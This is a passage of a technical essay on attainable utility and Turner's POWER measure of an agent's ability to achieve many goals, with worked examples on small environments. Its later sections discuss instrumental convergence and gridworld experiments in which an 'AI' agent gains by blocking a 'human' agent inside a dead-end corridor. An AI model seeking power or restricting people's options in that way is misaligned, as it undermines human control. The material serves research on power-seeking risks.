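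The name "zero-shot" is somewhat misleading. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the term usually means doing well at a new task on the first attempt with no prior data, whereas these methods infer z from a dataset that already contains rewards. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) instead has the agent find the rewards by trial and error, using the trained model's policies to explore. Bagot has so far tested this only in a simple environment.

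In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) examine whether forward-backward representations can do what Touati and Ollivier intended. They prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state–action pairs. With a smaller d, the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

This happens in the fork if B keeps only two numbers, R(1) and R(2) + R(3). The reward function (0, 1, −1) then gives z = (0, 0), so the predicted value is 0, but the optimal value at state 1 is 1. For (0, 1000, −1000), the prediction is still 0 and the optimal value is 1000. The error is unbounded because the rewards are, so the theorem doesn't establish how well the method does on typical reward functions.

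Zheng and colleagues also found a difficulty in training: F and the policy π_z depend on each other, so each must be learned while the other is still changing. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge therefore fails, although the updates might still converge.

They tested this in an environment that differs from the fork only in that the agent can also stay in the first state. After 100,000 training steps, the predicted visit ratios still had an error of about 0.04. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the visits of the fixed policy that collected the data. It then improves on that policy once, by choosing the action with the highest Q-value under it. All its measured errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, the original method tries to learn optimal values, while one-step FB learns the values of a fixed policy.

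Zheng and colleagues then compared seven methods on ten sets of tasks with simulated robots. Each set had four tasks in the ExORL benchmark and five in OGBench. They averaged scores over eight training runs, or four when the input was images. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations for the two forward-backward methods. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks | Original FB | One-step FB |
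|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 ± 40 | 379 ± 26 |
| Cheetah | 271 ± 46 | 378 ± 56 |
| Quadruped | 246 ± 31 | 645 ± 15 |
| Jaco (robot arm) | 10 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 ± 5 | 30 ± 9 |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 ± 8 | 11 ± 6 |
| Single cube | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 |
| Scene | 6 ± 4 | 8 ± 2 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 ± 3 | 14 ± 3 |
| Scene, from images | 13 ± 2 | 16 ± 4 |

One-step FB scored higher than the original in eight of the ten rows, and its score was 1.4 times as high on average. Only the cheetah, quadruped and Jaco results differ by more than the two standard deviations combined. Among all seven methods, one-step FB was best or within 5% of the best in five rows.

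A single improvement step can still miss the best plan, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the five-state example above, suppose the data came from a policy that moves from state 2 to state 4 only 5% of the time. The move from state 1 to state 2 has a Q-value of 0.25 under that policy, so the agent again goes to state 3 for a value of 1 and misses the value of 5 available through state 2.

### From optimal values to transitions

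The reverse problem is to recover the environment from the landscape. Turner proves that this is possible in a finite deterministic environment. The optimal value functions, each paired with its reward function, determine γ and all the transitions up to relabelling, but not what the actions are called or whether two actions have the same effect.

The proof needs only one reward function per state, its indicator, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. An agent rewarded by the indicator of s does best to reach s as soon as possible and return as often as it can. If the shortest route from another state to s takes k steps, the optimal value at that state is γᵏ times the optimal value at s. Among the other states that can reach s, those with the highest value are therefore one step away, and dividing their value by the value at s gives γ.

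Once we know γ, we can find every other state with an arrow into s, because its value is γ times the value at s. If s has an arrow to itself, the optimal value at s is 1/(1 − γ). If the agent can return to s only by a longer loop, the value is lower, and if it can never return, the value is 1. If no state can reach any other, every state must lead to itself, so each has the value 1/(1 − γ), and we can solve for γ from that value.

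The fork has three indicator reward functions:

| Reward function | V∗ at state 1 | V∗ at state 2 | V∗ at state 3 | Arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | None into state 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 → 2 and 2 → 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 → 3 and 3 → 3 |

In the second row, state 1 is the only other state with a positive value, so it must lead to state 2 in one step. Dividing state 1's value of 1 by state 2's value of 2 gives γ = 1/2. State 2's value equals 1/(1 − γ), so state 2 also leads to itself. State 3 has a value of 0 because the agent can never get from there to state 2. The third row gives the other two arrows in the same way.

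This procedure uses the optimal values at all states. Adding paths between states 2 and 3 doesn't change the landscape at state 1, but it raises the value at state 3 in the second row from 0 to 1, which reveals the new arrow from 3 to 2.

The landscape and the transitions contain the same information here but take up different amounts of space. In a deterministic maze with 96 squares and four actions, a list of next squares has 384 entries, while the indicators' optimal values form a table of 9,216 numbers.

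Visit distributions also determine the environment, even when transitions are random. Turner proves that two environments have the same visit distribution functions, after matching up their states, exactly when they have the same transitions up to relabelling. Subtracting the initial visit from each function, dividing by γ and letting γ approach 0 gives the distribution of the next state, because visits after the first step vanish in the limit. If the path towards state 2 of the fork ended in state 3 one time in five, the result would be (0, 0.8, 0.2).

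We can recover a deterministic environment from its visit distributions at a single γ, or from only the non-dominated ones if we know them as functions of γ. Turner conjectures that a single γ is also enough for stochastic environments.

### What the optimal values leave out

The landscape itself doesn't always determine a stochastic environment. Suppose we add a third action at state 1 of the fork that leads to state 2 with probability p and to state 3 otherwise. For any reward function R, the new action's Q-value is R(1) + pR(2) + (1 − p)R(3), which is never more than R(1) plus the larger of R(2) and R(3). The agent can already reach either state with certainty, so the new action never raises an optimal value. The landscape is therefore the same for every p, and the same as it was without the action.

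In general, the landscape misses only actions whose next-state probabilities are a weighted average of those of other actions. First, the reward function that gives 1 everywhere has an optimal value of 1/(1 − γ), which determines γ. Now choose any list of numbers v, one per state. Exactly one reward function has v as its optimal values, because we can rearrange the Bellman equation to get

R(s) = v(s) − γ × max over a of [ sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × v(s′) ]

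If we know the landscape, we can look up this reward function and solve for the maximum on the right. Doing this for every v gives the support function of the next-state distributions at s, and therefore their convex hull. The corners of the hull are the next-state distributions of the actions that aren't weighted averages of others.

Indicators alone are no longer enough for this. Suppose γ = 1/2 and state 1 has two actions. One leads to absorbing state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the other leads to absorbing state 3 or 4 with equal probability. Adding a third action that leads to 2 or 4 with equal probability leaves the optimal values for all the indicators unchanged. But for a goal that gives a reward of 1 in each of states 2 and 4, it raises the optimal value at state 1 from 1/2 to 1.

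We also need to know which reward function goes with which optimal values. In Turner's example, the optimal values at three states are 1.5, 1 and 1.4, with γ = 1/2. These values fit the fork with the reward function (0.8, 0.5, 0.7), but they also fit the fork without the path from state 1 to state 3 if the reward function is (1, 0.5, 0.7).

If rewards can be any real numbers, knowing all the optimal value functions doesn't help us recover the environment unless we also know their reward functions. By the rearranged Bellman equation, every list of numbers is then an optimal value function in every environment. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, Turner notes that the unpaired value functions still reveal γ, since the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). They can also distinguish the two environments in his example. The optimal values (0, 0, 1.4) are possible in the environment without the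 path to state 3, but in the fork the value at state 1 would have to be at least 0.7.

### Recovering transitions from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover transition probabilities from the actions that a sufficiently competent agent chooses for different goals, without knowing any optimal values. A goal is either a sequence of actions to take or states to reach, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. There are no rewards or discounting, and the agent's success on a goal is its probability of achieving that goal.

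The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, where the agent can reach every state from every other state. It also assumes that the transition probabilities don't change over time, the agent fully observes the state, and its policy is deterministic. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The original fork doesn't meet these conditions because the agent can't leave state 2 or state 3.

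Suppose instead that both states lead back to state 1, and that the action towards state 2 succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent achieves its goal if it takes one action first and then reaches state 2 in at most 7 of 10 attempts, or if it takes a different action first and then reaches state 2 in more than 7. Since the agent can't control how the attempts turn out, its first action is a bet on whether more than 7 will succeed.

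An optimal agent bets on more than 7, which has a probability of 0.68. If we raise the threshold to 8, it bets on at most 8, which has a probability of 0.62. Its choice changes at a threshold of 8 out of 10, so we estimate the transition probability as 0.8. More attempts make the estimate more precise.

For a transition with true probability P and estimate P̂, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

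For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.06. It rises to about 0.18 at δ = 0.9, when the agent may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate. Rare transitions are harder to recover. Even for an optimal agent, a transition with probability 0.001 has a bound of about 0.0045 at n = 101, more than four times its probability.

The agent has to be good at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. But the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal of depth n, because the proof that these probabilities can be recovered uses only n particular goals.

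They also tested agents that didn't satisfy the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. The estimated transition probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The experiment used one small environment, so it doesn't show how well the method works elsewhere.

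Turner's theorem recovers exact transitions from exact optimal values, but only for deterministic environments. Richens and colleagues recover approximate transition probabilities from an imperfect agent's choices, including in stochastic environments. Their goals can also specify actions. If the fork is changed so that the agent can return to state 1, a goal can therefore require it to take the gamble between states 2 and 3 repeatedly, and its bets then reveal p. Turner's reward functions depend only on the state, so they can't make the agent take the gamble. The result from Richens and colleagues shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent plans with a model of it.

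*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose randomly, provided δ is below 1/2. The betting procedure needs this restriction because a random agent could pick its first action by tossing a fair coin and then carry out the attempts properly. This agent would succeed half the time, which satisfies the competence condition at δ = 1/2 for every threshold, but its first action would give no information about the transition.

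Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming that one δ holds for all goals. They prove that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent whose deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal falls short on some sufficiently deep goal. This makes it doubtful that we could recover the transitions as precisely as we like by increasing n. It doesn't contradict the theorem for a fixed n, especially since that theorem's proof requires competence on only n goals.

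Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. For P = 0.8, n = 50 and δ = 0.01, their error bound is about 0.012, compared with 0.081 from the general theorem. However, their main procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it can't by itself certify an unknown transition.

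## Averaging over reward functions

The attainable utility landscape gives each state a separate value for every goal, so it ranks one state above another only if the order is the same for all goals. Even in the three-state fork, the order depends on the goal. To get one number per state, Turner and colleagues choose a probability distribution over reward functions and average the optimal values over it. They connect this to the dispositional view of power in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

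### Average optimal value

For a distribution D over reward functions, the average optimal value of state s is

V∗_D(s) = E[ V∗(s, R) ], with R drawn from D

For each reward function drawn, the agent knows the function and follows the best policy for it. The average of the resulting optimal values is at least as high as the optimal value for the average reward function, because optimal value is a convex function of the reward function.

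Unless stated otherwise, the examples below draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues also use this distribution in their examples because it has the highest entropy on that range, so it assumes the least about which rewards are likely. Other distributions can rank the states differently. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that we can't always rank options by power without information about the agent's final goals.

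With γ = 1/2, the optimal value at state 1 of the fork is R(1) + max(R(2), R(3)). The first term averages 1/2 and the second averages 2/3, so the average optimal value is 7/6. The optimal value at state 2 is 2R(2), which has a lower average of 1.

Turner and colleagues point out two defects in this measure. The first is that it counts the reward of the present state, which the agent can't influence. Suppose we instead draw R(1) between −1 and 0 and leave the other rewards unchanged. The average optimal value at state 1 falls to −1/2 + 2/3 = 1/6, below the 1 at state 2, although the agent at state 1 has the same choice as before. When every state has the same average reward, as in the original example, the present reward adds the same amount to every state's average and doesn't affect the ranking.

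The second defect is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At state 2 it is 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 1/2, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. The agent is stuck in the same state in all three cases, so the value rises only because later rewards count for more.

### POWER

Turner's measure, which he writes in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, corrects both defects. Subtracting R(s) from V∗(s, R) leaves the discounted rewards from the next step onwards. The weights on these rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this total and averaging over reward functions gives

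POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V∗(s, R) − R(s) ]

The weights on future rewards are now 1 − γ for the next step, (1 − γ)γ for the one after, and so on. At γ = 1/2, the first three weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect when it pursues each goal as well as possible.

In the fork with γ = 1/2, the factor (1 − γ)/γ is 1. At state 1, subtracting R(1) from the optimal value leaves max(R(2), R(3)). The larger of two uniform draws is below v only if both draws are, which has probability v², so its mean is 2/3. In general, the largest of n uniform draws has a mean of n/(n + 1). At state 2, the subtraction leaves 2R(2) − R(2) = R(2), which has a mean of 1/2. So POWER is 2/3 at state 1 and 1/2 at states 2 and 3. These values are the same for every γ, because an agent that leaves state 1 collects the same reward at every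 later step.

POWER also depends on how reliably the agent can carry out its choice. If the path towards state 2 ended in state 3 one time in five, the agent's best expected reward would be max(0.8R(2) + 0.2R(3), R(3)). This equals 0.2R(3) + 0.8max(R(2), R(3)), so POWER at state 1 would fall from 0.667 to 0.633.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent at state A can stay there or move to state B, but from B it must return to A. The agent has two options at A, as it does at state 1 of the fork, but if B has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER at A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.611 at γ = 1/2. This is between the POWER of a dead end, 1/2, and that of a state from which the agent could choose to stay at either A or B, 2/3.

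The average discards much of the landscape. States 2 and 3 of the fork have equal POWER but suit opposite goals, so someone who knows the agent's goal should use the optimal value for that goal instead. The size of a state's POWER also means little by itself, because adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the POWER of every state, and doubling every reward doubles it. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the natural baseline is 1/2, the average for an agent with no choice.

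### Bounds

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, gives general limits on POWER when each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution X. With |S| for the number of states,

E[X] ≤ POWER(s) ≤ E[ max of |S| draws from X ]

The lower bound holds because an agent that chooses a policy without looking at its reward function still collects E[X] per step on average, and the best policy can't do worse. The upper bound holds because a weighted average of rewards can't exceed the highest reward in the environment.

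For γ strictly between 0 and 1, POWER equals the lower bound exactly when the state has only one visit distribution. It equals the upper bound exactly when the agent can move to any state, including its current one, in one step with certainty and can then stay there. For uniform rewards in the fork, the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4. States 2 and 3 are at the lower bound. State 1 is below the upper bound because the agent can't stay there. Adding an action that lets it stay would raise the state's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4.

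The upper bound is generous in a large environment. In a maze with 96 squares it is 96/97, or about 0.99, but an agent that moves one square at a time can't be on the best square straight away. Turner also proves a tighter bound that counts how many states the agent could be in after exactly t steps. If N(t) is that number, then

POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) × sum over t ≥ 1 of γᵗ⁻¹ × E[ max of N(t) draws from X ]

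In the five-state environment used earlier to illustrate successor features, an agent starting in state 1 can be in state 2 or 3 after one step, and in state 3, 4 or 5 from then on. At γ = 1/2, the bound is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 3/4, or about 0.708, while the general bound for five states is 5/6, or about 0.833.

The true POWER of state 1 is 0.6875, which is below the tighter bound because the agent can't always be in the best state at every step. If state 3 has a higher reward than state 2 but a lower reward than state 4, the agent has to give up either the better first step or the better permanent position. In a deterministic environment, the bound is exact if all the states the agent could be in at a given step lead to the same next states, or if each of them leads only to itself. In both cases, being in one state rather than another never takes away a later option.

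### Forced delay and the discount rate

A forced delay is a stretch of the path where the agent has only one possible next state. If ℓ such steps lead from s to s′, and rewards are independent draws from X, then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × E[X] + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′)

A delay moves POWER towards the mean because the agent collects average rewards along the way. Three forced steps before state 1 of the fork reduce POWER from 0.667 to 0.521 at γ = 1/2, but only to 0.662 at γ = 0.99. Turner also states the result for other reward distributions, but the formula for them omits a factor of 1 − γ from the term for rewards collected along the way.

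The discount rate can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose that an agent in the "early" state can choose between two next states, both of which lead to the same absorbing state. An agent in the "late" state has to move to state 1 of the fork, where it chooses between two absorbing states. The first agent can choose where to spend the next step but not where it ends up, and for the second agent it is the other way round. With uniform rewards, their POWER is:

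| State | Formula | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1 − γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2 | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Late | (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.650 |

The early state has more POWER than the late state when γ is below 1/2, and less when γ is above 1/2. As the first row shows, a higher discount rate doesn't always mean higher POWER.

Turner defines POWER at γ = 0 as its limit as γ falls to 0, where only the next step counts. In a deterministic environment with uniform rewards, this limit is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of possible next states, regardless of where those states lead.

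As γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on the long-run average rewards that the agent can get, so a choice that affects only the order of events loses its value. Suppose the agent can go to either of two states but then has to alternate between them forever. It goes to the better one first, which gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ), or 0.556 at γ = 1/2. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.501, barely above the value for an agent with no choice.

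In this limit, moving can't increase POWER. If the agent can get from s to s′ with certainty, anything it could achieve from s′ is worth just as much from s. All states therefore have the same POWER when the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. At lower discount rates, an agent can gain POWER by moving, as it does when it moves from the late state to the fork.

Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the width of the reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of two such states can differ by at most 0.01.

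Turner also states that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. His proof relies on the continuity of POWER in γ, which isn't sufficient, because two continuous functions can cross infinitely often as they approach a common limit. The statement would follow from his unproved conjecture that POWER is a piecewise rational function of γ. Under that conjecture, the range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, POWER is a ratio of two polynomials on each, and two different ratios of polynomials can cross only finitely many times.

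### Exact computation and sampling

Each non-dominated visit distribution is optimal for one region of reward functions. Integrating the agent's future rewards over each region, weighted by probability, and adding the results gives the exact value of POWER after the usual rescaling. In the fork, half of the reward functions give state 2 the higher reward, and R(2) averages 2/3 among them, so this region contributes 1/3. The region where state 3 has the higher reward also contributes 1/3, for a total of 2/3.

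Larger environments can have a great many regions, each with as many dimensions as there are states. Turner gives a shortcut for environments where the agent's routes fall into groups with independent rewards, for example because the groups share no states after the start. The probability that the best route overall is worth less than v is then the product of the probabilities that each group's best route is worth less than v.

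For example, suppose an agent can choose between three absorbing states. Two have uniform rewards, each below v with probability v, and the third has a reward that is below v with probability v². The best of the three is below v with probability v × v × v² = v⁴, so POWER is 4/5. A choice between four states with uniform rewards has the same POWER, because the third state's reward is distributed like the better of two uniform draws.

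The five-state environment also has two such groups. At γ = 1/2, going to state 3 is worth R(3) after rescaling, and going through state 2 is worth ½R(2) + ½max(R(4), R(5)). If the second route is worth y, the better of the two is worth (1 + y²)/2 on average over R(3). The average of y² is 3/8, so the POWER is 11/16, or 0.6875, as stated above.

Most environments are too large or too interconnected for this, but sampling still works. One draws n reward functions from D, solves the Bellman equation for each, and averages the rescaled future rewards at each state. For rewards between b and c, Turner bounds the probability that the estimate at a given state is off by ε or more:

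P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² / (c − b)² )

For rewards between 0 and 1, about 740 samples are enough to estimate POWER to within 0.05 with 95% probability, and about 18,400 are enough to come within 0.01. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but the work per sample depends on both that size and γ. Repeated Bellman updates reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size in about 7 rounds at γ = 1/2, but can need about 460 at γ = 0.99. Each solution covers every state, so the same samples can be used to estimate POWER at all of them. Turner conjectures that an efficient exact method also exists.

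### Maps of POWER in gridworlds

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) report part of a series of experiments that estimated POWER in this way. They used gridworlds, small environments made of square cells where an agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Harris and Suo were interested in instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. The series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, also includes a post on POWERplay, an open-source toolchain for this kind of study.

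In one experiment, each sampled reward function gave every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. The optimal policy was computed for each function, and the resulting POWER of every cell was plotted as a heat map. On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. An agent in the centre can reach any cell within two steps, while an agent in a corner needs four to reach the opposite corner.

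The main environment was a maze with 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, with little variation within each type of cell. The formula for γ = 0 predicts this pattern. An agent at a dead end can stay or leave, so the formula gives 2/3. It gives 3/4 in a corridor, where the agent has three possible next cells, and 4/5 at a junction of three paths, where it has four.

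At γ = 0.99, the highest values were instead in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo compared two junctions that each had four possible next cells. The agent might need ten or more steps to reach its best cell from one junction, but never more than seven from the other. The two junctions had about the same POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the more central one had more POWER for the far-sighted agent. Harris and Suo found the same shift from many local high points to a few central ones on an irregular 220-cell grid.

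They describe POWER as more concentrated for far-sighted agents. This claim is about how cells rank within one map, because each map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest. If moves always succeed, the values of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a strong contrast in colour can represent a small difference in what the agent can achieve.

### Two agents

When a second agent is present, what the first can achieve depends on what the second does. Requiring each agent's policy to be a best response to the other's (a Nash equilibrium) wouldn't always give a single POWER for each state, because a game can have several equilibria with different values.

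Harris and simonsdsuo avoid the problem by training the agents one after the other. They call the first agent H, for human, and the second A, for artificial intelligence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent. The two draws can be identical, independent or something in between.
2. Find the best policy for H while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and find the best policy for A against it.
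4. Calculate the future rewards of both agents when they follow these policies, and average over many draws.

The order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would be effectively fixed while it learned. A state now consists of both agents' positions.

For A, this is the usual definition of POWER in an environment whose transition probabilities include H's frozen policy. The environment changes with H's goal, so the average covers H's goals too. H's POWER is instead the average performance of a policy it learned while A moved at random. H can't adjust that policy once A has learned to exploit it, so its POWER can be lower than what H could attain by responding to A.

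The presence of another agent also weakens the link between having options and being able to achieve goals. Removing an action can never raise an optimal value in an environment with one agent, but it can in an environment with two. If two drivers are heading towards each other and one visibly can't swerve, the other's best response is to swerve.

Harris and Suo first tested the definition on the three-by-three grid, which has 81 joint states. When both agents had the same reward function, they necessarily had equal POWER in each state. H had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.9206) than when they swapped positions (0.9139), plausibly because A, which knows H's policy, makes better use of the centre for their shared goal.

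When the reward functions were independent, states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Across the joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The POWER correlation rose to zero only when the reward functions had a correlation of about 0.2, although this figure depends on how they mixed identical and independent rewards.

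The agents could pass through each other, but they still interfered with each other because Harris and Suo drew rewards separately for each combination of positions. H's reward therefore usually depends on where A is, and an A with more freedom to move can take the pair to combinations that suit A but are no better than random for H. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, neither agent could affect the other's POWER, and the correlation over all joint states would be exactly zero. The negative correlation is a result about agents with preferences over each other's positions, and it doesn't extend to independent goals in general.

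In the maze, they used independent reward functions throughout and compared two versions of the rules. In the first, the agents could share a cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In the second they couldn't, which leaves 930. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

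For short-sighted agents, the ban on sharing a cell made the correlation less negative. Harris and Suo illustrate this with two joint states in which H is in the same place. In one, A is next to H in a corridor, and in the other, A is at a junction, where it has more options. When the agents could share a cell, H had more POWER with A in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653). Under the ban, A blocked one of H's moves when it was in the corridor, and H had less POWER with A there (0.640) than at the junction (0.651). Being adjacent also lowered A's POWER, so the two agents' POWER moved together in such states.

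For far-sighted agents, the ban made the correlation more negative. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A can trap H inside by blocking the exit. H's POWER was low and A's was highest when H was in the corridor and A was close enough to block it in. Harris and Suo mention that signs of the option to trap H appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they don't show the data.

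They conclude that short-sighted agents "collaborate" to avoid each other and that far-sighted ones compete. The maps don't establish this, because the agents were maximising their own rewards, not POWER. The correlations also weight every joint state equally, however rarely the agents would enter it. The results come from a single maze, and the correlations have no error estimates. The blocked corridor is stronger evidence, since the maps show the positions where A gains from being able to restrict H, whatever A's goal is.

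## Which details of the state are left out

In Harris and Suo's two-agent experiments, agents that could share a cell affected each other's POWER only because each agent's goal could depend on where the other one was. Whether a change in the state affects attainable utility therefore depends on which differences between states a goal can take into account. Turner's 2020 post suggests that nobody has to choose these differences in advance, because the landscape "automatically excludes irrelevant details about the world state". The post also presents the landscape and the environment as encoding the same information. Both claims can hold only if the environment's transitions also leave out the irrelevant details.

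### The case against measuring impact by the state

Turner argues against a view he once held, that an event's impact is mainly about how it changes the state of the world. One could measure that change by how far particles move, or by which objects turn into different objects, as when a vase becomes a pile of shards. Turner asks readers to find cases where the rule about objects disagrees with their intuition. His own examples include losing your keys, being locked in a room and failing a critical test, which all matter a lot but change few objects. He also imagines someone jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach, which changes the state enormously but, he says, doesn't matter to us.

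Turner also considers whether our sense of impact, if it were a direct function of the state, would depend on our ontology, meaning our account of what the world is made of. He asks readers to imagine that they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day, and then receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as important as usual, which suggests that the feeling doesn't depend on ontology.

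The other possibility is a function of the state that stays the same whatever ontology a person has. Turner argues against this using ontological crises, such as when someone reads about physics and concludes that there are only particles, so love can't exist. If the function were fixed, what feels important wouldn't change during a crisis. But Turner recalls that during his own crisis he was unsure what was a big deal, and that his sense of this returned to normal when the crisis ended. He thinks this happened because a person who no longer knows what is worth wanting can't tell how much of it is attainable.

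The evidence here is a prediction about a feeling and one person's memory. It counts more against theories that describe the state in terms of particles than against those that use everyday terms. Someone who has never heard of atoms still knows their bank balance, so a theory based on bank balances also predicts that the bonus feels the same. Turner would reply that we track bank balances because of what money lets us do, and that a theory of states weighted by how much we care about them is a more complicated version of attainable utility.

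Turner adds in his notes that an ontology that treats everything as a single state would be ridiculous, but any ontology that can represent what you care about is good enough. The argument about the stars therefore relies on the goals people actually have, whereas the formal landscape includes every reward function.

### What the landscape provably excludes

Turner defines when two rewardless environments have the same structure of visit distributions. There must be a one-to-one matching φ between their states such that, for every state s,

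F′(φ(s)) = φ · F(s)

Here F(s) and F′(φ(s)) are the sets of visit distributions at the matching states s and φ(s), and φ · F(s) is F(s) with the entries of each distribution reordered according to φ.

Turner notes that changing how states are represented, renaming states, renaming actions, and adding superfluous actions all preserve this structure. An action is superfluous if, in every state, some other action has the same next-state probabilities. For example, adding a second button that does the same thing as the first doesn't change what the agent can achieve.

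If we swap the names of states 2 and 3 in the three-state fork, the set of visit distributions at state 1, which contains (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), stays the same. The distribution (0, 2, 0) at absorbing state 2 becomes (0, 0, 2) at the renamed state 3. We also have to relabel the reward function, so (0, 3, 2) becomes (0, 2, 3). The agent still gets the most reward in the same place as before, and it can achieve just as much.

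How we encode a state is irrelevant in the same way. We could represent the three states by numbers, words or photographs, provided each state has exactly one photograph. But if the photographs also show whether a cloud is overhead, and we count each photograph as a state, there are more states, so we have a different environment rather than a new encoding of the old one.

The landscape also leaves out redundant gambles, such as the one between states 2 and 3 of the fork, but this doesn't erase any difference between two states.

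### Every difference between states matters to some goal

Turner proves that for any two different states s and s₁, and any γ below 1, s has a non-dominated visit distribution that isn't available at s₁. As with opportunity cost, this is because an agent at s₁ needs at least one step to reach s. If the reward function gives 1 at s and 0 everywhere else, the agent can achieve at most γ times the optimal value at s.

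This is true even if the difference between the two states is trivial, so every difference affects a landscape that includes every reward function.

The arrangement of the stars can also affect a goal's optimal value. Suppose the stars have two possible arrangements, x and y, and the agent's own situation is one of the three states of the fork. A full state consists of a situation and an arrangement, so there are six states, and the agent's actions don't affect the arrangement. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 in every state with arrangement x and 0 in every other state. With γ = 1/2, its optimal value is 2 if the stars are in arrangement x, and it falls to 0 if someone rearranges them into y.

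This loss is larger because the agent can never reach the stars. If it could restore their old arrangement in k steps, it could still achieve at least γᵏ times the original value, but because it can't, it loses all of that value.

The change doesn't affect POWER. At state 1, POWER is 2/3 in both arrangements if the rewards of all six states are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, because the agent can choose between two absorbing states in each. But for an individual goal, the best future reward differs between arrangements x and y by 4/15 on average. Half of the goals do better after the change and half do worse, and the gains and losses cancel in the average over goals.

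### Splitting a state of the fork

Trivial details can change POWER. The following calculation uses Turner's definition and the same uniform rewards, but it is not his. Suppose state 3 of the fork is a valley containing a single pebble, which can lie on either of its two sides. If we count this detail as part of the state, state 3 becomes two absorbing states, 3a and 3b.

The effect on POWER at state 1 depends on who determines the detail. If the agent can choose between 3a and 3b, it has three possible destinations instead of two. The largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

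If a fair coin decides between 3a and 3b, the agent's expected reward from going there is A = ½R(3a) + ½R(3b). For a fixed A, the larger of A and R(2) averages (1 + A²)/2. A has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, so the mean of A² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. POWER is therefore (1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48, or about 0.646, which is lower than before the split.

Now suppose that reward functions have to ignore the pebble, so R(3a) = R(3b). POWER is then 2/3 whether the agent or the coin determines the detail.

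The differences grow if the detail has more than two versions. If state 3 has n versions, POWER at state 1 is (n + 1)/(n + 2) when the agent chooses the version, and 5/8 + 1/(24n) when chance picks one with equal probabilities:

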